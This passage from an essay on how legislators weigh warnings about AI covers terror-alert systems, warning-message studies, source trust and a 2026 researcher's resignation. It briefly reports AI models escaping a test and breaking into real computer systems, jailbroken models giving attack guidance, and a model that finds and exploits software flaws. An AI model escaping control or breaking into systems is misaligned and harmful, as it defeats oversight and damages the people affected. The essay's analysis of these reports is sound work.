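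Local responses weakened over time. Phoenix put its police on twelve-hour shifts for the first orange alert, in September 2002, but not for later ones. Utah raised its own alert level the first time but stayed at yellow afterwards because the later alerts lacked specific information. The government also gave people grounds for suspicion. In February 2003 it lowered the level from orange to yellow so that it could return to orange, rather than go to red, when the Iraq war began. By August 2004, 38% of likely voters believed that the alerts might serve political purposes. After the London bombings of July 2005, the department raised the level for public transport, although its secretary said there was no specific, credible information about an imminent attack in the United States. A month later it lowered the level because it knew of no specific threats.

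No one could tell the successful alerts from the false alarms. The United States raised its terrorism alert level to orange eight times by mid-2007, and none of those alerts ended because the authorities broke up a terrorist cell.

Secrecy was only part of the problem. In polls from 2003, 73% of Americans could name the current colour and 57% thought the system gave useful information, but only 9% had changed their daily routines. Most Americans lived far from any likely target and had nothing obvious to do, so a full account of the intelligence might not have changed their behaviour. The evidence on officials is better because many said what information they lacked, and some acted differently when they received it.

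In 2009 a task force appointed by the homeland security secretary, Janet Napolitano, reviewed the colour-coded alert system. Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009) quotes the panel as finding "indifference" at best and, at worst, "a disturbing lack of public confidence". The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel to Homeland Security* reports that members disagreed about whether to abolish the colours but agreed unanimously that any system keeping them would need reform. The department's announcement, reproduced in City of Miramar's *DHS Discontinues Color-Coded Alert System*, credits the review as the basis for the changes that followed.

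The replacement took effect in April 2011. In the Department of Homeland Security's *The New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011), Napolitano promised that each alert would summarize the threat, describe what the government was doing and what people could do to protect themselves, and carry an end date. The department would issue an alert only when it had information about a specific or credible threat. That standard was so demanding that the department had issued no alerts by December 2015, when it added a looser kind of notice, called a bulletin, for general dangers. Requiring specifics in every warning stops officials from raising false alarms, but it also leaves them no way to pass on a serious worry that they can't yet specify, and many warnings about AI are worries of that sort.

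### Why people wait for more information

The virologist's aide telephoned a company and a professor before deciding whether to believe her letter. Researchers call this search for confirmation "milling", and the delay it causes can lead to deaths in a fast-moving emergency.

*Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices* (Bean, Liu and colleagues, 2014) tested whether a better message could shorten the delay. American phone alerts were then limited to 90 characters, enough for little more than the name of the danger and an instruction such as "take shelter". The researchers wrote alerts of 90, 140 and 1,380 characters about imaginary emergencies that would strike within an hour. About 2,000 people read them online and another 155 in a laboratory. The table shows the share of participants who scored above the median on each measure. "Interpretation" combines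 understanding the message, believing it and deciding what to do.

| Message | Interpretation | Feeling that it applied to them | Inclination to mill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard alert, 90 characters | 33% | 38% | 54% |
| Same length, contents reordered | 44% | 59% | 52% |
| 140 characters | 43% | 37% | 54% |
| 1,380 characters | 80% | 66% | 29% |

Adding fifty characters to a warning made almost no difference to milling (searching for and confirming information), but a message of a few paragraphs reduced it sharply. *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2017) likewise found that people who read longer warnings were less inclined to mill.

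Long messages contain instructions as well as reasons, so either could be responsible for their effect. Bean and colleagues tested this by removing one element of the long message at a time. With the full message, 46% of participants scored above the median for milling, compared with 66% when the guidance on what to do was left out. Removing the description of the hazard hardly changed milling, but it cut the share who scored high on understanding the risk from 55% to 33%, and the share who felt that the message applied to them from 50% to 33%. So the description helped people see that they were in danger, and the instructions got them to act. Leaving out the sender's name did no comparable harm, though participants in an experiment have less reason than real residents to wonder who sent the message.

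Short messages did worst when the danger was unfamiliar. Among people who read 90-character alerts, 67% of those warned of a radiological emergency were above the median for milling (seeking confirmation before acting), compared with 53% for a gunman and 52% for a tsunami. With 1,380-character alerts, the three hazards were within a few points of one another. One emergency manager in a discussion group said they would act at once on an alert about a gunman or a flash flood, but would try to verify one about radiation. An AI system that resists control is much less familiar to most legislators than radiation, so a warning about it without an explanation would probably lead to a lot of milling.

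A message can also be too long. START's *Study shows longer emergency text alerts improve safety* describes follow-up work by the same research consortium, in which 280-character messages worked better than 90- and 140-character ones, and some people found 1,380 characters "too long". American alerts can now be up to 360 characters long, according to *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2023).

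These experiments measured what people said they would do in an imaginary emergency with an hour to act. A legislator usually has weeks or months, and checking a claim before acting on it is part of her job. An expert can still speed up the checking by naming an independent person who has seen the evidence or by linking to it. Bean and colleagues surveyed people who had lived through a severe flood in Boulder, Colorado, and found that those whose alerts contained a link had started checking the news and avoiding flooded areas sooner than those whose alerts had no link.

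### When publication is the danger

AI developers have sometimes withheld their evidence because they thought releasing it would cause harm. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. The company declined to release the full version, saying it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It did publish a small version, along with samples of the full model's writing. Outsiders could follow the argument but could not test whether the full model was as good as the samples suggested, and some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity.

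OpenAI then released larger versions in stages while outside groups studied them. In August, two Brown University graduates published their own replica. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 is weak by today's standards, and people still cite the episode as a false alarm. That is a little unfair, because OpenAI had described what might happen and set up a way to find out. But anyone who remembered GPT-2 had a reason to ask for proof the next time OpenAI called a model dangerous.

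The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, has argued since the 2000s that advanced AI could kill everyone. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep new research results private unless it explicitly decided to publish them. One of its concerns was that ideas for making AI controllable might also help someone make AI more powerful.

MIRI had explained online for years why it thought AI was dangerous, but it kept its attempts to solve the problem private, so donors and other scientists had to take the quality of that work on trust. In 2020 it reported that the research had not gone as well as it had hoped. In early 2024 it announced that it would put public communication and policy first. In September 2025 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Soares discussed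 at Harvard.

MIRI reached far more policymakers after it turned to public argument. It's hard to say how much of this was due to the new approach, since ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime and many more people wanted to know whether AI was dangerous.

### Silence at AI companies

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Its announcement accused him of not being "consistently candid" with the directors but gave no examples. Many observers guessed that the board had seen something frightening in the company's research. The rumours continued even after Emmett Shear, who briefly took over as chief executive, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

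Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. They complained that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. In May 2024 one of them, Helen Toner, gave some reasons in public. She said, for example, that the board had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, and that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

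The board's dismissal of Altman shows how quickly an audience can turn against people who will not explain themselves, but it's a poor test of how policymakers respond to warnings. The board was not warning anyone about a harm, and it mostly had to convince staff and investors. Many of them had a lot of money at stake, and some would have sided with Altman whatever the directors had said. Still, the employees criticized the board in their letter for not providing evidence.

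In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies knew a good deal about the risks of their systems but had little obligation to share it with governments, and that broad confidentiality agreements kept employees from speaking up. Ordinary whistleblower laws were not much help because they mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

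The employees' letter disclosed no specific danger, but it explained why the details were missing, and readers could check the explanation. A few weeks earlier, journalists had obtained OpenAI exit documents under which departing employees could lose their shares if they criticized the company, and OpenAI had said it would not enforce those terms. The signatories also asked for things that companies could grant, including an anonymous way to raise concerns with regulators and a promise not to retaliate.

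Legislators could also address the problem. In September 2025 California passed a law that, among other things, protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. Many people had pushed for the law, and nobody can say how much the letter contributed.

Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter gave policymakers much less information. Sharma had led a team at Anthropic that researched safeguards against misuse. When he left in February 2026, he wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises. He added that he had seen how hard it was for people, including those at the company, to let their values govern their actions, but he did not say which actions he meant.

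Newspapers around the world reported the letter, but a legislator who read it could not have said which of Anthropic's practices, if any, had troubled Sharma, or what he wanted her to do. His reasons may have been confidential, or he may have been describing a general unease not prompted by any particular incident. Jacob Coxon wrote a very different letter when he left the company in September 2026, warning outright that AI could kill everyone. Sharma may not have been writing for legislators, in which case it would be wrong to call his letter a failure.

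### The sentence that worked

The best-known unexplained warning about AI was more successful than most of the well-explained ones. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a 22-word statement. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not describe how AI might cause extinction, cite evidence or ask for any particular law.

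Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, responded almost at once that the government was looking at it "very carefully". The following week he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address to the European Parliament. In an October speech, Sunak also quoted it and announced a government institute to test AI models. At the summit in November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm.

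The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on AI risk is hard to reconcile with the idea that people need reasons, because it gave none. The omission was deliberate. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, explained at the time that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message, and a single sentence allowed people who agreed on little else to sign. A detailed account of how AI might go wrong would have given each of them something to object to.

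One explanation is that the sentence persuaded people because of who signed it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who had made modern AI possible, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Other people had been saying much the same for years, at greater length and with better arguments, but no prime minister had quoted them. The sentence would have attracted little notice if an unknown student had written it. The number of signatories mattered as well as who they were, and the effect of a long list of names is a question about agreement among experts.

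The statement's success also depended on reasons that its readers could find elsewhere. Hinton had left Google at the beginning of the month and was explaining his fears in many interviews. GPT-4 had come out in March, so officials could try a powerful model for themselves. Six days before the statement appeared, Sunak had discussed the risks with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. He had been able to question three of the signatories in person, which very few recipients of an unexplained warning can do.

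Earlier that spring, in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, published a letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter gave reasons over several paragraphs and eventually collected more than 30,000 signatures, but no government imposed a pause. A pause was a demanding request, whereas a government could agree that preventing extinction should be a priority without committing to any particular action. The heads of the leading laboratories also did not sign the letter, so its failure doesn't show that giving reasons was a mistake.

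Governments needed reasons once they had to decide what to do. Before the summit, the British government published its own paper on what the most capable models could do and how they might cause harm. In his October speech, Sunak told the public that they didn't need to lose sleep over extinction yet, and described nearer dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The countries at the summit also backed an international scientific report on AI risks, which Bengio later led. A sentence signed by famous scientists put the subject on the agenda of several governments within a few months, and officials then spent much longer gathering the explanation it left out.

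### Showing the evidence to a few people

People who can't publish the reasons for a warning can still show them to some decision-makers. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held separate classified briefings for staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. The companies discussed what their newest models could do in cyberattacks and what this meant for infrastructure such as power and water. OpenAI gave several such briefings to congressional committees that week, and another to the White House.

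In a closed room, an aide can ask the questions a public letter leaves open, and the expert can answer without informing an attacker. But if a member then proposes a bill based on what her staff heard, she can tell colleagues who were not there only that the matter is serious and that she may not say why, so they get an unexplained warning from a politician instead of an expert. Independent scientists cannot correct mistakes in evidence they never see, and in this case the companies giving the briefings also had an interest in how Congress would regulate them.

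Policymakers who have access to secret evidence may not study it. Before Congress voted in October 2002 to authorize war with Iraq, senators could read a classified intelligence report of about 90 pages on Iraq's weapons. The full text recorded doubts from some government analysts. *The Washington Post* later reported that no more than six senators had read beyond the five-page summary.

Independent testing partly solves this problem, because an outsider can examine the dangerous material and publish a conclusion that doesn't reveal it. Claude Mythos Preview is the fullest example so far. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and limited access to selected organizations, because it could quickly find security flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. Publishing all the flaws would have helped criminals attack that software, but publishing none would have left the public with only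 the company's word for what the model could do.

Anthropic described in detail some flaws that developers had already fixed, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For other flaws, it published only a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from a document describing the flaw. Changing one letter of the document produces a different code, and nobody can work out the text from the code. Once a flaw has been fixed, Anthropic can release the document, and anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that the company had written it in April. Other experts can then judge whether the flaw was serious.

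The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested Mythos Preview. In its tests, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it. The institute cautioned that the network had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so the result did not show that the model could break into a well-protected company. The tests checked one part of Anthropic's claim, but the company was still the only source for the number of unrepaired flaws.

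At a House roundtable that month, many members openly worried about what Anthropic had disclosed, the news agency AP reported. Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked the panel whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, did not think AI would kill anyone in the room, but he urged the government to put serious money into safety research. The evidence on Mythos Preview shows that it can find flaws in software, which supports a warning about cyberattacks much better than a warning about the end of humanity.

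### Demonstrations and the charge of staging

In the same month, members of the House Homeland Security Committee saw a different kind of evidence at a briefing on jailbroken AI models, which someone has manipulated into ignoring their built-in safety limits. According to Axios, they saw how a person could use such tools to carry out a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Republican from Texas, afterwards called it "very scary", given how little time anyone had spent typing questions, and said that AI needed guardrails. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, was struck by how easily anyone could obtain the tools, and thought Congress was "light years behind".

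The members could understand what they saw without following a technical argument or knowing the presenters' reputations. A demonstration is also hard to dispute. When the virologist wrote to the legislature, a company lobbyist could tell the aide that the model refused dangerous requests. If the aide had watched the model answer one, that assurance would have hurt the company more than it helped.

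Sceptics reply that demonstrations are staged. The presenter picks the model, the questions and the attempt that worked, and the audience does not see the failures. This kind of selection can mislead politicians whether the presentation is meant to frighten or impress them. In 2015 Joe Biden, then vice president, toured the blood-testing company Theranos and praised it as the laboratory of the future. The journalist John Carreyrou later reported that the company had arranged a room of its machines to look like a working laboratory for the visit.

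If a company says that its model never gives dangerous help, a single real example from a staged demonstration refutes the claim, however carefully the presenter chose it. The same example is much weaker evidence that the model usually complies, or that an attacker would succeed with its advice. A member of Congress watching a model describe an attack can't tell whether the plan would work, or whether an ordinary search engine would have turned up the same material, in which case the model has added little to the danger.

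Presenters can deal with most of this by giving up some control. They can state how many attempts failed, run the same request through a search engine for comparison, and let members or their staff choose the questions. An outside specialist who has seen the full answers can tell the committee whether they were accurate, without repeating them. Presenters can do all of this without explaining how they got past the model's safety limits.

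## Trust in the source: competence, honesty and interest

Legislators can seldom test an AI model themselves, so they depend on what others tell them about it. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) gave three grounds for trusting someone: ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is skill in the subject at hand. Integrity means keeping to principles that the person doing the trusting accepts, such as telling the truth. Benevolence means wanting to help that person, apart from any profit motive.

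A source can have one of these without the others. Suppose the aide who read the virologist's letter asks around about the company's new model. The company's chief engineer knows the model better than anyone, but he has hidden bad test results before and wants the amendment to fail. A lobbyist for a rival knows little about the model and doesn't care about the aide, but she admits that she supports the amendment because it would hurt a competitor. The aide's brother wants him to get the decision right, but he has never used a chatbot and tends to exaggerate. The aide could still ask the engineer how the model works, as long as he asks someone else whether it is safe.

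Competence is also limited to particular subjects. A scientist who can explain how an AI system learns may have no idea whether China would sign a treaty, but a committee may well ask her about both in the same hearing.

### Two suspicions about a speaker

Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978), in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, described two reasons why a listener might discount what a speaker says. The listener may suspect knowledge bias, meaning that the speaker's background has shown her only part of the truth, or reporting bias, meaning that she knows more than she is willing to tell this audience. A researcher who has spent her whole career among people who fear AI may honestly report everything she believes and still show knowledge bias, because she has heard few good arguments on the other side. A chief executive who privately worries about his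 company's model but tells investors that it is safe shows reporting bias.

In one experiment, American students read a speech in which a political candidate attacked a company for polluting a river. The speech persuaded them more when they were told that the candidate had business ties, or that he was speaking to the company's supporters, than when they were told that he was an environmentalist speaking to other environmentalists.

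A candidate who accuses a company of polluting a river, in front of the company's friends, is obviously not trying to please them. Listeners have to find another reason for the speech, and the simplest is that the river is polluted. Similarly, when the head of a company speaks against his own interest by saying its product is dangerous, listeners have little reason to suspect him of hiding the danger to protect sales. He may still be wrong, because his colleagues may all share the same mistaken belief. The effect also depends on what listeners think the speaker's interests are, and people disagree sharply about the interests of AI companies.

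### When trust matters most

In *Perception of Hazards* (2000), Siegrist and Cvetkovich asked students to rate the risks and benefits of 25 technologies and activities, their knowledge of each, and their trust in the authorities responsible for it. When students knew little about a hazard, those who trusted the authorities thought it less risky and more beneficial. For hazards they knew well, trust made no significant difference. A senator who grew up on a farm can judge a warning about drought for herself, but if she hears that a language model has learned to deceive its makers, she will probably rely on how much she trusts the person telling her.

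That study measured trust in the people managing the hazard, which is why more trust went with less fear. With AI, a senator who trusts the companies to control their systems may likewise worry less, while one who trusts a scientist who says the companies can't will worry more. This matters for campaigners who want politicians to trust AI experts, because many of those experts work for the companies.

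Siegrist's 2021 review, *Trust and Risk Perception*, concluded that trust matters, but that the strength of its link to risk perception varies with the hazard and the people surveyed. A correlation also doesn't show whether trust or the attitude to the hazard came first. People may distrust the regulator of genetically modified food because they already dislike the food, and Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005) found some support for this in Britain. Likewise, a legislator who already thinks fears about AI are silly may decide that the scientist warning him is a crank.

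### Academics, company heads, staff and campaigners

Surveys suggest that the public trusts universities on AI more than companies. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2023) surveyed people in 17 countries. At least three-quarters had confidence in universities and research institutions to develop, use and govern AI in the public's best interest, while about a third lacked confidence in governments and in commercial organizations. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. The figures for AI experts were not much lower, at 55% and 53%. Both surveys predate the events of 2026, and neither asked people whom they would believe about a danger. Their answers to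 that question might differ somewhat, because a person who distrusts a company to build AI safely can for that reason believe it when it admits to a problem.

Most academics do not profit from selling a model, though some advise AI companies or used to work for them. Their main weakness as sources is limited access. A professor usually sees a new model when everyone else does, so what she says about unreleased systems depends on what companies choose to show her. She may also have built her reputation on an early prediction and be reluctant to retract it.

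Company heads know what their unreleased models can do, but have a great deal of money at stake. Their employees also see the models early and can lose their jobs for criticizing them, so a legislator learns less from an employee's praise than from an employee's criticism. Former employees can speak more freely, but often still own shares. Harrison Dupré reports in *Leaked OpenAI Documents Show Sam Altman Was Clearly Aware* that OpenAI gave some departing staff only seven days to sign an exit agreement that put their shares at risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign, although he believed he would lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

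Advocacy groups exist to promote a position, so a legislator expects warnings from a group that campaigns against AI and learns little from one more. She would learn more if the group said that a danger was smaller than it had thought. The groups also reach her indirectly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI safety organizations were signing up online content creators, so some of the voters who write to her about AI may be repeating a campaign's message without knowing it.

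Opponents of these groups often point to their funding, much of it from donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* cites a total of $5.9 billion over six years. But that figure comes from the Bull Moose Project, itself an advocacy group, and includes many kinds of grants and political causes. The AI industry also spends heavily on influence. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes millions of dollars for lobbyists, advertisements and events, and tens of millions for elections.

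### Do companies warn for their own benefit?

Many sceptics think that AI companies talk about catastrophe to advertise their products or to get regulation that suits them. Some steps in this argument are much stronger than others.

The argument begins with a claim that is hard to dispute, that the companies' owners gain when people believe AI is powerful. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Bourgi reports in *Elon Musk didn't sell a single share in SpaceX's record $85.7B IPO* that Anthropic's seven founders sold $1.96 billion of their own shares. This was only about 1.4% of what they owned, so each founder still had shares worth nearly $20 billion.

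The next step in the argument is that a warning of catastrophe makes the product look powerful. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) attributes this view of the companies' warnings to sceptics. An investor may well reason that a machine able to threaten humanity could also replace accountants, but he may also worry about lawsuits or a ban. A company that only wanted to advertise could say that its models will cure cancer, which sounds just as powerful without frightening anyone. Companies say that too, so the sceptics have to explain why they would add a warning of catastrophe.

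A second version of the argument is that companies want regulation because large firms can afford to comply and small rivals can't. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, unlike other company heads, has called for mandatory vetting, The Philadelphia Inquirer noted. Such a rule could keep newcomers out, depending on how legislators write it. California's 2025 law, which Anthropic supported, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it mostly spares small companies. Other firms seem less keen on regulation than the argument implies. OpenAI and others have welcomed oversight in public but at times warned privately against rules they considered too burdensome, Hindustan Times reports. That behavior is consistent with wanting only the rules that suit them or with wanting no rules at all.

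Some companies have acted on their warnings in ways that look expensive, which weakens the sceptic's argument that they would issue the same warnings whether or not they were true, and that the warnings are therefore not evidence. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from most customers. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training in the summer of 2026, after their models broke into real computer systems during tests. In September, Sam Altman said it would be inadvisable for OpenAI to sell shares to the public that year, mainly because of safety concerns.

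The cost of that delay is hard to establish. The Israeli newspaper Globes acknowledged that OpenAI might have been planning the delay anyway, and Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) had already reported that the sale was slipping towards the following year. OpenAI also reportedly raised money privately in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so it still had access to funding. To judge whether a company means what it says, policymakers should look for a cost it could have avoided, such as the sales it gave up by restricting a finished model.

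Even if the objection is entirely right, it shows only that the company's word is worthless as evidence, and the danger is as likely as it was before anyone spoke. A roofer who tells a homeowner that her roof leaks stands to gain from saying so, but the roof may still leak. The homeowner would be sensible to ask someone who doesn't repair roofs to look at it, and to be just as careful with a salesman who tells her the roof is fine. Jensen Huang, who then ran the chip maker Nvidia, called predictions of AI armageddon irresponsible, and Nvidia earns most of its money by selling chips to the companies building AI.

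### What a costly signal proves

A costly signal is an act, such as giving up a job, that would be unattractive to someone who did not believe the warning. The economist Michael Spence made the idea famous in 1973 with the example of education. A degree can show an employer that an applicant is able, even if she learned nothing useful, as long as less able people would find it too hard to get one. In the same way, resigning can show that a researcher is afraid of AI if people who aren't afraid would rather keep the salary.

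An invented example shows how much giving up shares should raise trust in a warning. Suppose that half of the researchers who say they fear AI are sincere, and that 10% of the sincere ones would give up shares because of that fear, compared with 1% of the others. If a researcher gives up her shares, the chance that she is sincere rises from 50% to about 91%. Now suppose that sincere warnings prove right 20% of the time and insincere ones 5% of the time. The chance that her warning is right rises only from 12.5% to about 19%. Even a larger sacrifice could not raise it above 20%, because sincere warnings are right only that often.

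People have made great sacrifices for false beliefs. Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transit worker, clearly believed that Judgement Day would begin on 21 May 2011, and he spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements warning people about it.

The calculation assumes that a sacrifice is evidence of accuracy only because it is evidence of sincerity. That is a little too strict, because someone who is about to give up a lot of money has a good reason to check her facts first. But checking helps only if the facts are available, and nobody can look up whether a system that doesn't exist yet will obey its makers.

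Staying in a job doesn't prove that a person is insincere. A safety researcher may believe that her company is taking a terrible risk and that she can reduce it more from the inside.

### Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", and accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* quotes him in Turkish as adding that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press, but express their fears in private. If that is true, the companies are understating their worries in public, the reverse of what the advertising theory predicts.

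His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and members of Congress soon cited him. Fortune (2026) pointed out that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, so his rank can't explain the attention.

Coxon studied mathematics at Cambridge and won a silver and a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He worked for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from text, images and code. Will DePue, a former OpenAI colleague, described him in Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* as a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocal about safety. Coxon's background makes him a good source on how fast the models are improving, but he had not worked on alignment, the separate field that studies whether anyone can control them.

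Coxon could also report what his colleagues believed, and two of them soon confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger as adding that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, said in a personal capacity that employees worried more the more senior they were.

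Both men knew more about alignment than Coxon did, and they still worked for a company that was about to sell shares to the public. Their support is good evidence about what Anthropic's researchers think and about the lack of a plan, since they would know both. It is weaker evidence that the catastrophe will happen, because people who work together can share mistakes. Hubinger's estimate also covers the ten years to 2036, whereas Coxon was talking about the end of the decade.

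Coxon had seen less wrongdoing at Anthropic than the headlines implied. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. He rejects the label "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets. Fortune (2026) criticized his post as vague and without proof, and said it was more likely to cause anxiety than change.

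#### What he gave up

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. His loss was real but is hard to measure, because journalists did not report what the shares would have been worth, the resignation brought him fame, and he had good prospects of other work.

Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI. At Stanford University on 9 November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked whether they undermined his credibility. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that Coxon agreed the shares were "blood money" and explained, "I like money, bro". A few days later, he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organizations but did not name them, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

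The shares made him look like a hypocrite, but they gave him more reason to keep quiet than to warn. He was asking governments and companies to slow AI development, which would probably have made OpenAI less valuable. At Stanford he also admitted that he was not sure he had been right to leave, and thought he might have done more good by staying to work on safety.

#### The charge of coordination

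Critics soon questioned whether Coxon had acted alone. Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, shared posts with questions about whether he was coordinating with non-profit groups that warn about AI. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) accepted that Coxon was technically able and seemed sincere. But Goertzel argued that Coxon had belonged to an organized movement before he joined either company, and that it had helped him publicize his resignation.

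Coxon answered that he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Mint reports that one of them, Kokotajlo, told him he was right to quit. Coxon told *The Washington Post* that he had not worked with any organization to promote the announcement before posting it, but he acknowledged gathering about ten people in a group chat to help spread it.

Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* summarizes a more specific allegation, which the news site Pirate Wires published on 24 September. Pirate Wires alleged that DEY., a communications firm that has advised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had been helping Coxon with media appearances. It cited two unnamed people and an email of 9 September in which the firm tried to book him for an interview. That same day, the Fox News presenter Bret Baier had asked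 Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", and Coxon replied, "Not at all". Neither Coxon nor the firm answered Pirate Wires' requests for comment.

*AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, treats the email as proof that he misled Baier. If the firm was already working with him when he answered Baier, his answer was at best incomplete, though he may have thought Baier was asking about his decision to resign. The email is dated the day after his post, so it does not contradict what he told *The Washington Post*.

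If Coxon did mislead Baier, a legislator has reason to doubt what he says about himself, including how independent he is. She has less reason to doubt his account of his colleagues' fears, because Hubinger and Marks confirmed it under their own names. Accepting help with publicity is ordinary, and an inexperienced person in demand for broadcast interviews would be unwise to refuse it, but he would lose less trust by saying who was helping him.

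Coxon gave fuller reasons in testimony to the New York City Council on 5 October. According to The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*, he said that developers do not know how to prevent models from forming goals of their own and lack the safeguards to stop models from acting on them. He cited OpenAI's models, which had escaped a test in July and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and he asked the most advanced companies to slow down. A council member who distrusted Coxon could still have read OpenAI's own report on the break-in.

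## Agreement, disagreement and uncertainty among experts

Two experts can seem competent and honest and still contradict each other. Suppose the committee considering the virologist's amendment also invites a computer scientist, who testifies that people can't learn anything from the new model that they couldn't find in a textbook. Both witnesses have doctorates, and neither has an obvious reason to lie. The members have to vote without being able to repeat the tests.

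In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) thought that a non-expert can sometimes have good grounds for believing one expert over another who disagrees. He listed five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track records. His examples were mostly questions that somebody eventually settles, such as whether a medicine works. Some of these kinds of evidence help much less with a catastrophe that has never happened.

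### Judging the experts

Goldman called statements that a non-expert can check "exoteric" and those that only an expert can check "esoteric". An aide can find out whether a company has published its safety tests, but only a specialist can say whether its model's advice would help someone grow a virus. The important parts of a technical argument are mostly esoteric, so a committee can't judge them directly, but it can watch how the witnesses answer each other. If a virologist answers every objection and a computer scientist never answers hers, that is some sign that the virologist knows more. Goldman warned that a well-coached witness can give the same impression.

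This method works as well for unprecedented dangers as for familiar ones, because people can argue about something that hasn't happened. But the best-known people on both sides of the AI debate have had years to prepare their replies, and few ever lack an answer. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, questions whether non-experts can reliably judge between experts.

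Credentials show that other specialists think a person has mastered a field. But a prize for inventing a way to train neural networks is weak evidence that the winner can foresee what a much more capable system would do. Some researchers study loss of control full time, but many chose the subject because they were already worried about it.

An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to discover. Goldman cited a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of papers sponsored by non-profit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He was more concerned about biases that affect a whole field, because the other experts a legislator consults will share them. For example, researchers may exaggerate their evidence to attract funding. A sceptic could make this charge against people funded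 by AI safety grants, and a campaigner could make it against the much larger number of engineers paid to build AI.

Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and check. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't.

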